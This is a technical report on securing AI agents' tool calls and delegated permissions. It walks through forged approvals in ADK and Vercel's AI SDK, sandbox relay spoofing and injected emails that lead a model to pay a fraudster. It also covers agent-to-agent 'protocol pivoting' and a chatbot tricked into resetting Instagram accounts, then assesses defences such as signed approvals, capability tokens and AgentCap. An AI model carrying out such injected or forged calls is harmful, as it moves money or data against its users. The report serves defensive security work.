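Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer require a person's confirmation before a sensitive tool runs. The harness holds the call, sends out a confirmation request and waits for the reply. NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists three things that ADK failed to check when a reply arrived:

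- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was about to run it
- whether the tool required confirmation at all
- whether the arguments matched those of the original call

An attacker who could write to the session history could therefore approve a call that the model never made, or change what a real approval applied to. For example, after the user approved a €1,840 payment to the paper supplier, the attacker could substitute a different account number. According to trackr.live, this means auditors can't rely on an approval record from before the fix, by itself, to show that the payment that ran was the one the user saw.

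Google scored the flaw 9.3, assuming that the attacker needs no login or other privileges. In practice, whether the attacker needs them depends on how the developer has protected the session history. Version 2.5.0 adds the missing checks.

The same release fixes a second flaw, in a mode for resuming interrupted tasks. In that mode, ADK accepted tool calls inside user messages and could run them without calling the model. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that Google issued no separate CVE number, the usual public identifier for a software flaw, because the mode is off by default. A firm that tracks flaws only by CVE number would therefore miss this one.

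### Signed approvals in Vercel's AI SDK

In June, before the CoreBreak talk, Vercel fixed a similar flaw in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building chat applications and agents. In the usual setup, the server keeps no record of the conversation, so the user's browser sends the whole history with each request. According to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*, a client could forge a message containing a tool call marked as approved, and the server would run it with arguments the client chose. Vercel credited Anthropic's AI model Claude and the company's security team with finding the flaw.

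The AI SDK now checks the arguments against the tool's required format and reapplies the developer's approval rules before running the call. But a user could still invent an approval for a well-formed payment, so developers can also have the server sign its approval requests. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* describes how the server uses a secret key to calculate an HMAC, a short code that depends on the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments. When the approval comes back, the server checks the code and refuses the call if any of the three has changed. The browser never receives the key, so it can't produce a valid code for another payment. Signing is off until the developer supplies a key.

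The first version of these signatures joined the fields with line breaks, but the fields could themselves contain line breaks, so different fields could produce the same text. For example, if ↵ stands for a line break, a tool named A↵B with the call ID C produced A↵B↵C, and so did a tool named A with the call ID B↵C. A signature for one was therefore valid for the other. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36* records the correction, an encoding in which different fields always produce different text.

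A signature also can't show whether someone has already used an approval. Since the server keeps no record of the conversation, a payment tool should itself reject any call ID that it has already processed. The AI SDK also doesn't support this kind of approval for sub-agents' tools, so the firm would probably have to give the bank tool to the office assistant's orchestrator if it wanted a person to approve transfers this way.

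### Vercel's single-use authorizations

The CoreBreak findings concern Vercel's packages for running two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. These agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. Tools that need passwords or cloud access run outside it, on the host, and a relay passes tool calls from the sandbox to the host. The relay accepted a request if the sending process's command line contained the path of an approved helper program. A malicious process could pass this check by including that path in its own command line. Permission depended on which program seemed to be running, which is a form of ambient authority.

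NIST's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the flaw in the Codex package, although it names the OpenCode package by mistake, and NIST's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* describes the one in OpenCode. Exploiting the flaw requires untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious software library or a build script. That code could then use the host's tools to look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. The flaw is probably easier to exploit than the requirement for untrusted code suggests, since a sandbox exists to contain such code.

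Vercel removed the path check. The relay now accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorization for that exact tool name and input. Each authorization must come from a tool call that Vercel's software observed in the model's output.

1. The model proposes a transfer of €1,840 from the operating account to the paper supplier.
2. The software that observes the model's output, called the bridge, creates an authorization for the transfer tool with exactly those arguments.
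3. The sub-agent's program in the sandbox sends the transfer request to the relay.
4. The relay compares the request with the authorization, uses up the authorization and passes the request to the bank tool.

If the calendar plug-in runs in the same sandbox, it can still send requests to the relay. But a request for €9,000 or with a different account number matches no authorization. If the plug-in repeats the original request after the payment, the authorization has already been used. If the sub-agent crashes before sending its request, the authorization soon expires.

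This authorization is a channel token that lets one message pass from the model's proposal to one tool. It specifies the tool and its input and can be used only once. The bridge creates a token only when it observes a call from the model, so the plug-in can't create one. This replaces a check on who was asking with a check on whether this particular call has permission.

The protection against reading may be weaker. The NIST entries mention a match on the tool's name and input, but no secret that the requester must present. If the relay checks nothing else, the plug-in could send the same request before the sub-agent does. The bank would still pay the right supplier the right amount once, but the plug-in would get the receipt, which shows the firm's new balance. A secret that only the sub-agent's process holds would prevent this, provided the sandbox stops its processes from reading each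 other's memory.

### Evidence of real attacks

Nobody has publicly established whether attackers used these flaws before the fixes. The vendors' advisories don't address the question, according to The Hacker News. Ingber and Ivgi sent working demonstrations to the vendors and have not published them. trackr.live found no public evidence of real attacks and notes that the flaws came to light through coordinated disclosure, not an incident investigation.

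The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, because a forged call can be hard to find afterwards. An investigator would look for a tool that ran without the model calling it. AWS's general audit log records who called the agent and when, but may not contain the messages. More detailed traces can show the order of events if the customer has turned them on. Even then, a search that only checks whether the model ran before the first tool would miss a forged call later in the same trace.

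### Genuine calls that the attacker chose

All these repairs check where a call came from, not whether it is permitted. Like bound tokens, they don't help when an injected email misleads the model itself, because the resulting call does come from the model.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) cites his own benchmark of how often models propose such calls. The attacks presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The attack texts all come from one author, so the percentages are a poor estimate of attack rates in actual use, but they show that a model making a call is weak evidence that the user wanted it.

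One possible response is to check what led the model to propose the call. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is still a work in progress, combines this check with single-use authorizations much like Vercel's. An authorization for a refund of 12.00 would not permit one of 1,200.00. Before issuing an authorization, the software would check whether the instruction came from the user or from retrieved text, a tool's output or another agent. If the source of a payment instruction is unknown or untrusted, the software should refuse the payment or refer the decision to a person.

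The office assistant would then need a person's decision for nearly every payment, because every invoice arrives by email, which makes the payment's source partly untrusted. The firm would be safer but would lose much of the benefit of automation.

### The ScopeGate audit

Mellafe Zuvic proposes checking the arguments instead. He first examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex) and of the agent toolkit from the payments company Stripe. By default, none of the four checks the concrete arguments of each call against a policy before running the tool.

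LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right format, and run it. LlamaIndex checks that the name exists and passes the arguments on. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer restrict the available actions and the API key's permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Because developers can add their own checks, Mellafe Zuvic describes this as a gap in the defaults and doesn't claim a vulnerability. He did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may check more.

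He calls the existing restrictions "capability gating". By "capability" he means a tool on the list available to the model, and a model with the transfer tool on its list can propose any payment. A capability as this report uses the term could be limited to one payment.

His own control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and applies five rules to every call:

1. Scope. The tool must appear in the operator's policy.
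2. Authorization. Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, must be on a list of approved values.
3. Money ceiling. The amount must be a finite number between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. Idempotency. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that helps prevent the tool from carrying out the same request twice.
5. Default deny. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a rule or causes an error.

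No model takes part in the decision, and the policy must not contain anything a model wrote or influenced. Otherwise the fraudster could use an injected email to add their account to the approved list and then request the payment.

In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain carried out a fixed malicious call that changed which account receives the merchant's money. ScopeGate refused the same call because the new account wasn't on its list of allowed accounts. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and unusual numbers.

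These tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which refused amounts greater than the €5,000 ceiling. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", is false, so the prototype accepted it. The current version requires the amount to be between zero and the ceiling, and NaN fails that check.

Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds and told the model the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. He acknowledges that the test covers one attacker with a limited budget, and that a longer attack might find a weakness.

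The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate calls is weaker. It allowed all ten in the main test, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

Vercel's relay and ScopeGate stop different calls. Suppose the firm's policy approves the paper supplier's account and sets a ceiling of €5,000.

| Proposed transfer | Check of origin | Check of payee and amount |
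|---|---|---|
| The model proposes €1,840 for the paper supplier | Accepts | Accepts |
| The calendar plug-in forges another €1,840 payment to the supplier | Refuses | Accepts |
| An injected email leads the model to propose a fraudster's account | Accepts | Refuses |
| An injected email leads the model to propose €4,900 for the paper supplier | Accepts | Accepts |

The last transfer gets through because ScopeGate checks each argument separately. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below the ceiling, but no rule connects this supplier with €1,840. ScopeGate also keeps no running total, so a misled model could make several such payments if the harness gives each one a new idempotency key. A capability limited to this one invoice would block the inflated payment and the repeats. But to create that capability, the firm needs a reliable record of what it owes, and in the office assistant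 that record comes from an email that a model has read.

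## Signed tokens passed to sub-agents

In October 2026, several news sites reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had shown how a malicious instruction can travel from one AI agent to another. In this technique, which he calls protocol pivoting, an agent finds the instruction in something it reads and passes it to a second agent as an ordinary task. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), the second agent may then carry out a request it would have refused from the attacker directly, because the request comes from inside the system. Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate, a French government digital service and the US federal government.

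The instruction enters through one protocol, such as the one agents use to message each other, and takes effect through another, often MCP. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that an MCP server may hold credentials and have access to internal services that the attacker can't reach. In Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an attacker could use a redirect to make the server contact addresses inside the network. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. A flaw in a Rapid7 export server, which let an attacker insert data into a database query, scored only 2.7.

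Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting a variety of prompt injection. That fairly describes how the attack begins, but the damage depends on the last agent having authority that the author of the planted text lacks. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) notes that each agent may be doing what its builders designed it to do, so a monitor that looks for a misbehaving agent would find little. Limiting the authority that comes with each task looks more promising.

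### Whose authority a sub-agent uses

A payments sub-agent with its own bank login can become a confused deputy, because the login has to cover every payment the firm might make. If sub-agents instead inherit all of the orchestrator's permissions, an attacker can reach the bank by misleading only the mail-reading sub-agent with an injected email.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a token to look up flights, but whose token also lets it buy a ticket and charge the company's card. The token is too broad because the issuer wrote it for a user or service account rather than for a task.

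The orchestrator needs a way to derive a token with fewer permissions from the one it holds, and the sub-agent must not be able to restore the permissions that were removed.

### Macaroons

Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014, tokens that any holder can restrict further but not loosen. They use a chain of keyed hashes, or HMACs, which Vercel's AI SDK also uses to sign its approvals. Nobody can compute a keyed hash without the key, or recover the key from the hash.

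Let *K* be a key that only the bank knows, and let H(key, text) be the keyed hash of a text. On Monday the firm wants to allow one payment to the paper supplier.

| Who adds the text | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Transfers from the operating account | *s*₀ = H(*K*, text) |
| Orchestrator's harness | Payment 7731, once only | *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, text) |
| Orchestrator's harness | Payee: the paper supplier | *s*₂ = H(*s*₁, text) |
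| Orchestrator's harness | At most €1,840 | *s*₃ = H(*s*₂, text) |
| Orchestrator's harness | Before 17:00 on Monday | *s*₄ = H(*s*₃, text) |

Each signature is the key for the next. The sub-agent receives the five texts and *s*₄, and sends them to the bank with its transfer. The bank recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₄. Then it checks that the transfer satisfies every restriction.

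To remove the €1,840 ceiling, the sub-agent would have to compute H(*s*₂, "Before 17:00 on Monday"). It doesn't have *s*₂ and can't derive it from *s*₄. It has the key for the next step, so it could add a sixth text that allows €9,000, but the €1,840 ceiling would still apply. But the orchestrator's harness must keep the earlier signatures secret. If *s*₂ ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can make a version of the token without the ceiling or the expiry.

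As with Vercel's signed approvals, the receiver has to enforce the "once only" limit, so the bank must keep a record of payment 7731 at least until the token expires at 17:00. The payment needs its own number because if the bank counted uses of the original token instead, paying the first invoice would use up the orchestrator's authority to pay the others.

Macaroons have limitations that later designs try to remove. Checking a macaroon requires *K*, and anyone who has *K* can also forge tokens, so in practice only the bank can check them. The restrictions are free-form text, which the bank has to interpret when the request arrives. A macaroon is also a bearer token, because keyed hashes don't prove who is presenting it. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead, but according to Niyikiza its rules are in a logic language, so whoever checks a token has to run a logic engine.

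### Deriving a token without asking a server

Niyikiza's own format is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. Its first version dates from March 2026 and carried an expiry date of 17 September. It uses public-key signatures, ties every token to its holder's key, and describes permissions as a list of tools with limits on their arguments. In the office assistant it would work like this:

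1. The firm's token issuer signs a root token that names the orchestrator's public key. The token lets the orchestrator authorize transfers of up to €5,000 to suppliers in the register, but not make them.
2. The orchestrator's harness writes a new token that names the sub-agent's public key. The new token permits transfers to the paper supplier of at most €1,840 and expires in ten minutes. The harness adds a hash of the root token and signs everything with the orchestrator's private key.
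3. The sub-agent's harness sends both tokens with the transfer call, and signs a proof that it holds the sub-agent's private key.
4. The bank tool checks the root token with the issuer's public key. It then confirms that the key named there signed the second token, that the hash matches, and that no limit has become wider. Finally, it checks the sub-agent's proof and the arguments of the transfer.

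The root token in this example is a delegation token, which permits its holder to derive other tokens but not to call tools. The draft requires a different key wherever a chain changes from delegating to calling tools, so the orchestrator can't make a payment with the key it uses to delegate. This rule would give little protection against a compromised orchestrator harness, which could generate another key and issue itself a token for calling the bank.

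If a token limits any argument of a tool, a call to that tool must contain all the arguments the token lists and no others. If the firm limits the payee and the amount but forgets the source account, the bank tool refuses a call that names the tax reserve as the source, because the token doesn't list that argument. To allow any value for an argument, such as the payment reference, the issuer has to list it with a wildcard. But an empty list of limits permits any arguments, so if the issuer's software accidentally drops the list from a root token, the token grants the broadest possible permission.

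OAuth, the common standard for granting software access to accounts, already lets an orchestrator exchange its token for a narrower one. In this procedure, called Token Exchange, it sends its token to an authorization server, which applies its policy and returns the new token. Each delegation takes a round trip to the server, and no agent can delegate while the server is down. The new token can list the earlier agents, but that list is only informational and doesn't prove that each step narrowed the token.

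Niyikiza considers the round trips impractical for agents that make many calls in quick succession or have an unreliable connection. The delay matters less for the office assistant, because three steps at 150 milliseconds per round trip would add less than half a second to a job that takes the models much longer. A central server also has the advantage that it can refuse a delegation because of something that happened a minute ago. SAGA, the scheme for admitting one agent to another, has a central Provider for similar reasons.

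The disagreement is sharpest over cancelling a token. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a travel agent that gives smaller budgets to other agents for flights and hotels. They want the user to be able to stop everything by revoking one token. If services check tokens entirely offline, they write, revocation is extremely hard or even impossible. They discuss three remedies:

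- Tokens could last about five minutes, so that agents have to keep renewing them. A revoked token then fails at the next renewal.
- The service could follow the chain back and check that every parent is still valid, which takes longer the deeper the chain is.
- The issuer could publish a compact cryptographic summary of all valid tokens, against which each token carries a proof. This involves complex cryptography.

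Subramanian and Sengupta think an online check is worth the delay in most cases. That seems right, at least for payments. The bank is online anyway and already has to record which single-use payments have gone through, so it can also keep a list of cancelled ones. Offline checking makes more sense for reading files or searching an index, where a few minutes of unwanted access usually do less harm.

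### AgentCap's check at every call

In these designs the orchestrator decides what the sub-agent may do. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) moves that decision into a policy engine that contains no model. A wrapper around the MCP tools sends the engine every call the model proposes. The engine signs a token for each call it accepts, and a gateway in front of the tool checks the token before passing the call on.

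The banking policy in their paper has a rule for sending money. It permits one call within 30 seconds, for one of two stated purposes, and protects the recipient field. Before issuing a token, the engine checks seven conditions:

1. The agent isn't in a sandbox because of earlier trouble.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalog.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient, have support from a trusted source.
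4. The purpose that the model declares is on the list for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds the tokens that this one requires. To send money, it first needs the token for reading the balance.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

The token lists the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of calls allowed. The gateway verifies the signature, then checks that the token hasn't expired or been revoked and has calls left. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token for the action and resource listed in it. Speed is not a concern, since the engine took a median of 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 to verify one.

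Suresh and Gao recognize that the declared purpose is a weak check because the model supplies it. An injected email can tell the model to declare that it is paying a bill. The check on protected arguments matters more. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as the text of an email. AgentCap refuses a protected argument if it appears only in untrusted sources.

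On Monday the user asks the office assistant to "pay whatever is due this week", which doesn't name a supplier. If the user's request were the only trusted source, AgentCap would refuse every payment. The firm can solve this by also marking the supplier register as trusted, and AgentCap will still reject a fraudster's account number from an email. The amount is harder to protect because the €1,840 appears only in the email. Protecting it would block the legitimate payment, but leaving it unprotected would let an injected email raise the payment to €4,900, as it can with ScopeGate. The token's budget doesn't prevent this, because it limits the number of calls and not the amount paid.

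The trust score starts at 0.8. Each anomaly, including each refused request, multiplies it by 0.7, so three anomalies lower it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. With the default settings, the agent loses its write permissions after two anomalies and goes into the sandbox after three. Recovery is slow, because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so with those defaults a single refusal would block new payment tokens until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. An attacker who can't steal money might still stop the firm from paying its bills by planting an instruction that leads to one refused call.

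### What a child token can and can't narrow

An agent that holds an AgentCap token can delegate it to a sub-agent in the same session, if the policy allows that type of agent to delegate to the other. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the call budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

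The parent signs each child token, which keeps the same action and resource. The budget and lifetime can't grow, and the depth must fall, so no chain can continue forever. The gateway works back from the last token to the first, checking each token's signature and limits and whether anyone has revoked it. It then checks the policy engine's signature on the original token. Checking a three-level chain takes about 0.15 milliseconds.

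These tokens address the simplest form of protocol pivoting. An agent can send another agent any message, but the message grants no permission, and the receiver can't act on it without a suitable token.

The rule is less flexible than those for macaroons or Niyikiza's tokens. Because the resource must stay the same, the orchestrator can't turn a token for bank transfers into one for transfers to the paper supplier, unless the catalog lists every supplier as a separate resource. The payee depends on the check of trusted sources before the engine issues a token.

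That check has a weakness that affects the office assistant. Suresh and Gao leave to future work the problem of tracking where information came from after it is summarized or passed from one context to another. The invoice record is such a summary. By the time an account number reaches the payments sub-agent, it is part of an order from the orchestrator. A builder could easily mark the orchestrator's orders as trusted, since they are the sub-agent's task instructions. The fraudster's account number would then count as trusted too, and the attack would succeed in much the way Mohiuddin describes.

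The rule compares each child's budget only with its parent's. A parent whose token allows three transfers could give two sub-agents a budget of three each, and both would satisfy the rule. Together they could make six transfers unless the gateway also counted their calls against the parent's budget, and the paper describes no such count. The travel agent in Subramanian and Sengupta's example could overspend in the same way. It passes $1,500 of its $5,000 to the flight agent, but a check that each budget is smaller than $5,000 would also accept $4,000 for flights and $4,000 for hotels.

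Suresh and Gao tested delegation in two small scenarios, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or reuse it in an unrelated session. Because the gateway's checks give the same answer every time, the small number would matter less if the attempts covered the main ways to misuse a token. But the attempts came from the system's designers, and the checks would not catch a misled parent agent that delegates a valid token or two sibling sub-agents that together overspend, since neither case breaks a rule.

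### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

The larger tests use a single agent with tools. AgentDojo contains 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 versions of them with an injected attack. InjecAgent adds 1,054 attacks. Suresh and Gao built 51 attack-free tasks from InjecAgent's material to measure how much AgentCap interferes with legitimate work. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

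| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with | Net loss of clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0 | 75.68 → 75.04 | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 62.24 | 6 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0 | 72.96 → 65.37 | 3 of 51 |

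Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so chance could account for some of the difference between losing three clean tasks and losing seven, though it can't plausibly explain the fall in attack success. The harm to task completion is clearer on InjecAgent, because AgentCap also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack there by 8 to 12 percentage points.

Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. In some, the attacker only wanted the model to write a particular answer, which requires no tool call and so never reaches the gateway. In others, the attacker changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. The rest targeted a protected argument but supplied the value through a field that the policy's author had forgotten to mark as untrusted. The policies were frozen before the tests, so the same gaps presumably existed when GPT-5.4 scored zero. GPT-5.4 apparently didn't follow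 the attacks that would have exploited them, so its score is partly due to the model rather than AgentCap. The attacks came from the benchmarks, and none was written to get around this particular policy.

Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand after reading the tool descriptions and the user tasks, an advantage that a firm might not have. Progent, an earlier system, has a model write the policy for each task at run time. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of AgentDojo's clean tasks, against 78.35% for AgentCap, because its policies often blocked legitimate arguments they didn't cover. A firm that can't foresee its users' requests would probably get results between the two.

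AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions. In the developers' own customer-service policy, it found a permission to delete customers that no agent could obtain, because using it required another permission that the policy forbade in combination with it. They also corrected a similar mistake in the banking policy.

One of the smaller scenarios shows why expiry times and budgets aren't enough by themselves. A version of the system with only those limits allowed eight calls before the budget ran out. The full policy allowed the legitimate calls and blocked all three malicious ones.

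### Keeping the token out of the context

Nobody can remove restrictions from the macaroon for the paper supplier, but it is still a bearer token and can leak from a model's context. A thief could only use it to pay the supplier its €1,840 before 17:00. Theft of the orchestrator's macaroon could do much more damage, because *s*₀ covers every transfer from the operating account. Secrecy therefore matters most for tokens at the top of the chain, which have the fewest restrictions.

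The harness can keep the tokens and give the model a label such as "payment authority A". The model includes the label in its transfer call, and the harness attaches the token. The label is useless to anyone who copies it, like an index number in an operating system's capability list. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, adds a token bound to a key that stays in the harness.

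Proving possession of a key doesn't necessarily protect the details of a request. Silverlock points out that DPoP, an existing standard for such proofs, covers the request's method and address but not its contents. A bank may use the same address for all transfers, so a proof made for a €1,840 transfer would also match a request for €9,000. The harness should therefore finalize the complete request, have the policy check it, and send it unchanged.

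Subramanian and Sengupta put the keys in a wallet, a separate program that accepts only a few kinds of structured request. The agent can ask the wallet to prove something to a service, for example that the user has enough budget left, but can't retrieve the credential behind the proof. Even a finished proof can leak if it passes through the model's context, so they recommend that the wallet send it directly to the service and tell the agent only whether the service accepted it. They present the design without experiments and warn that its security depends on careful implementation.

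They also want the wallet to use the same wording for every refusal, so that an attacker can't learn the policy by trying different requests. AgentCap instead explains each refusal to the agent, so that the model can find a permitted way to finish the job. The trust score makes AgentCap's choice easier to defend, because an agent that probes the policy gets only about three explanations before it goes into the sandbox.

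### Permissions that shrink during a task

A signed token doesn't change while it is valid, but the risk of letting an agent use it can change within seconds. An agent that can send email is fairly harmless until it has read something confidential. Silverlock's design therefore includes a "Trust Ratchet", which takes permissions away from a task when certain events occur and never returns them. The agent can regain them only by starting again as a newly authorized task.

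Silverlock illustrates this with a nightly finance agent that fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the firm's ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. The agent is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until it has removed the agent's access to the processor and the support desk and every checkpoint has confirmed the change. The agent then reads a ledger containing a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The model tries to do so, but the harness blocks the call. If the agent tries to connect to the support desk directly, the network blocks the connection.

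The model's only remaining way to send data out is to post the result of the comparison. A trusted program stores that result in a fixed format of status codes and totals and gives the model an identifier for it. The model can use the identifier to post the result but can't add any text.

In the office assistant, the same rule could remove the ability to send outside email as soon as the mail reader opens the mailbox. The restriction would also apply to the orchestrator and the payments sub-agent, since Silverlock counts all work on one task together. Otherwise the mail reader could pass what it had read to a sub-agent that could still send outside email.

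The drawback is that all checkpoints have to share the current state and block everything when they can't agree on it, so they lose the independence that Niyikiza's offline tokens provide. Silverlock also expects a coarse policy to block some harmless actions. He gives no measurements, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

### What a token leaves readable

All these tokens limit what an agent can do, but they don't hide messages. The calendar plug-in can still read the payment order and the receipt in the office assistant's shared list.

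The tokens can even expose more information. Niyikiza's tokens and AgentCap's are signed but not encrypted, so anyone who sees one can read it. With a chain of Niyikiza's tokens, the bank tool also receives the root token, which reveals that the orchestrator may authorize up to €5,000. The tool needs only the €1,840 figure. Subramanian and Sengupta try to reduce this exposure with signatures that let the wallet reveal only selected facts from a credential. The wallet also uses different keys for different services, so an airline and a hotel can't tell from the keys that they are dealing with the same traveler. Subramanian and Sengupta concede that an unusual combination of facts may still identify someone.

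The problem becomes harder when several people share an assistant. Silverlock describes a team in which Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. The assistant summarizes a discussion with Alice's permission, and then Bob asks it a question. Alice's token controlled access when the assistant fetched the figures, but they are now text in the model's context with no token attached. The assistant could use only what both people may see, but that would make it much less useful to Alice. Silverlock suggests labeling every item with the permissions used to obtain it and checking the labels before the assistant answers. He knows of no widely deployed system that does this end to end.

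## Channels as references in a programming language

Once Alice's revenue figures are text in a model's context, no token controls where they go next. An agent can avoid this by writing a program that fetches the figures, calculates with them and delivers the result, while the model that wrote the program sees only the names of the variables.

Permissions can also stay out of the model's context when they are references in a running program, because a reference, unlike a signed token, isn't text that the model could copy. Two components then share a channel only if each was given a reference to it.

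### The Endo Familiar demonstration

Endo, an open-source JavaScript framework, applies this idea to programs that don't trust one another. It runs them in a hardened version of JavaScript that better resists tampering. A background process called the daemon hosts these guest programs and has a public and a private interface. According to Endo's description of the daemon, a guest that needs something asks for it through the public interface and the user answers through the private one, so the guest can't approve its own request.

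The Endo Familiar demonstration applies this approach to an AI agent. *The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure* (2026) describes how the agent starts with almost no authority. It can read one document of instructions, and it receives further capabilities as the task requires them:

- writing to one particular file
- counting the letters in a string, inside a sandboxed compartment
- viewing a directory
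- summarizing the files in a directory on another machine

The last directory is remote, but the agent uses its reference as it would use one to a local directory, and the software behind the reference fetches the files over the network. A user can likewise give the agent a restricted stand-in for a file, which the agent uses exactly as it would use the original.

Stand-ins also make grants revocable, because a stand-in can be a caretaker with an off switch. Semgrep points out that switching it off takes effect immediately and that the resource doesn't need a record of who has access. In the office assistant, the payments sub-agent could ask for a way to pay the paper supplier, and the user would grant a caretaker for that one transfer, then switch it off. This works only if the user reads each request, which becomes less likely as requests increase.

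The article contrasts the demonstration with an attack on Instagram accounts at the end of May 2026. The attackers asked Meta's AI support chatbot to add a new email address to someone else's account. The chatbot sent a verification code to the new address and then issued a password reset link. The article argues that the attack would have failed at the first step if the support agent had no capability to add addresses. But some customers need to add a new address, and for them another part of the system has to establish who owns the account before it creates the capability. References don't help establish ownership.

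### Sealed boxes

In the office assistant, the mail reader sends its invoice record to the orchestrator through a shared list that the calendar plug-in can read and change. The simplest fix is to give the mail reader and the orchestrator a private channel. If the shared list has to stay, perhaps because other software depends on it, the message itself needs protection.

Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, described a way to do this without cryptography. He was concerned mainly with bugs rather than attackers, and thought programmers should treat any program with undiscovered bugs as if an enemy had written it, even if they had written it themselves. He distinguished three kinds of misuse: altering an object, discovering its contents, and passing off a different object as the real one. For messages, these are altering, reading and forging.

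His remedy is a function called Createseal. Each call returns a new pair of functions, Seal and Unseal, such that

Unseal(Seal(*x*)) = *x*.

Any other operation on the sealed value causes an error. Unseal also causes an error if the matching Seal didn't produce the value it receives. In the office assistant, this would work as follows:

1. When the assistant starts, its setup code calls Createseal. It gives Seal to the mail reader's harness and Unseal to the orchestrator's harness.
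2. The mail reader's harness seals the invoice record and adds the sealed box to the shared list.
3. The calendar plug-in can copy the box, but it can't read the amount or change the account number. It can write a false record, but it has no Seal to close the box with. If it makes its own pair of functions, the orchestrator's Unseal rejects the result.
4. The orchestrator's harness opens the box and gets the original record.

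The plug-in can still delete the box or add it to the list a second time, so the record needs a serial number, just as a signed message does. If the plug-in already has a reference to the record inside the box, it can also change the account number without opening the box, so the mail reader should seal a fresh copy.

The guarantees depend on which components hold each function. If every component has Seal and only the orchestrator has Unseal, any component can send the orchestrator a private message, but the orchestrator can't tell who sent it. If only the mail reader has Seal and every component has Unseal, they can all read the record and know it came from the mail reader. Morris preferred a simpler device for showing origin, the trademark, which marks an object without hiding its contents. The two arrangements resemble public-key encryption and digital signatures, except that the language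 enforces them and nobody has to store a key.

All of this happens in the harnesses, because a model can't hold a function or a box. Once the orchestrator's harness opens the box and puts the record into the model's context, the record is ordinary text again. The record stays protected only if the model works with it without being able to read it.

### Capture sets

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system in which the model writes its actions as short Scala 3 programs. The harness sends each program to an MCP server, where the Scala compiler checks it before it runs. The program can reach files, commands and the network only through a small library. Any agent that supports MCP can use the server.

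A check of this kind must find the places where a reference can escape from one region of a program. Morris had already identified them: an argument passed to an outside procedure, a result returned to an outside caller, or an assignment to an outside variable. His programmers would have had to inspect each of these places by hand. Scala's capture checking, which is still experimental, automates the inspection. It is conservative, so it can reject a harmless program.

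The compiler gives every value a type, which describes what kind of value it is, and a capture set, which lists the capabilities the value might use. A function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns no useful result. A function that only converts text to capital letters has the type `String -> String`. Its capture set is empty, so it is a pure function, meaning it can't write to a file, contact a server or print anything.

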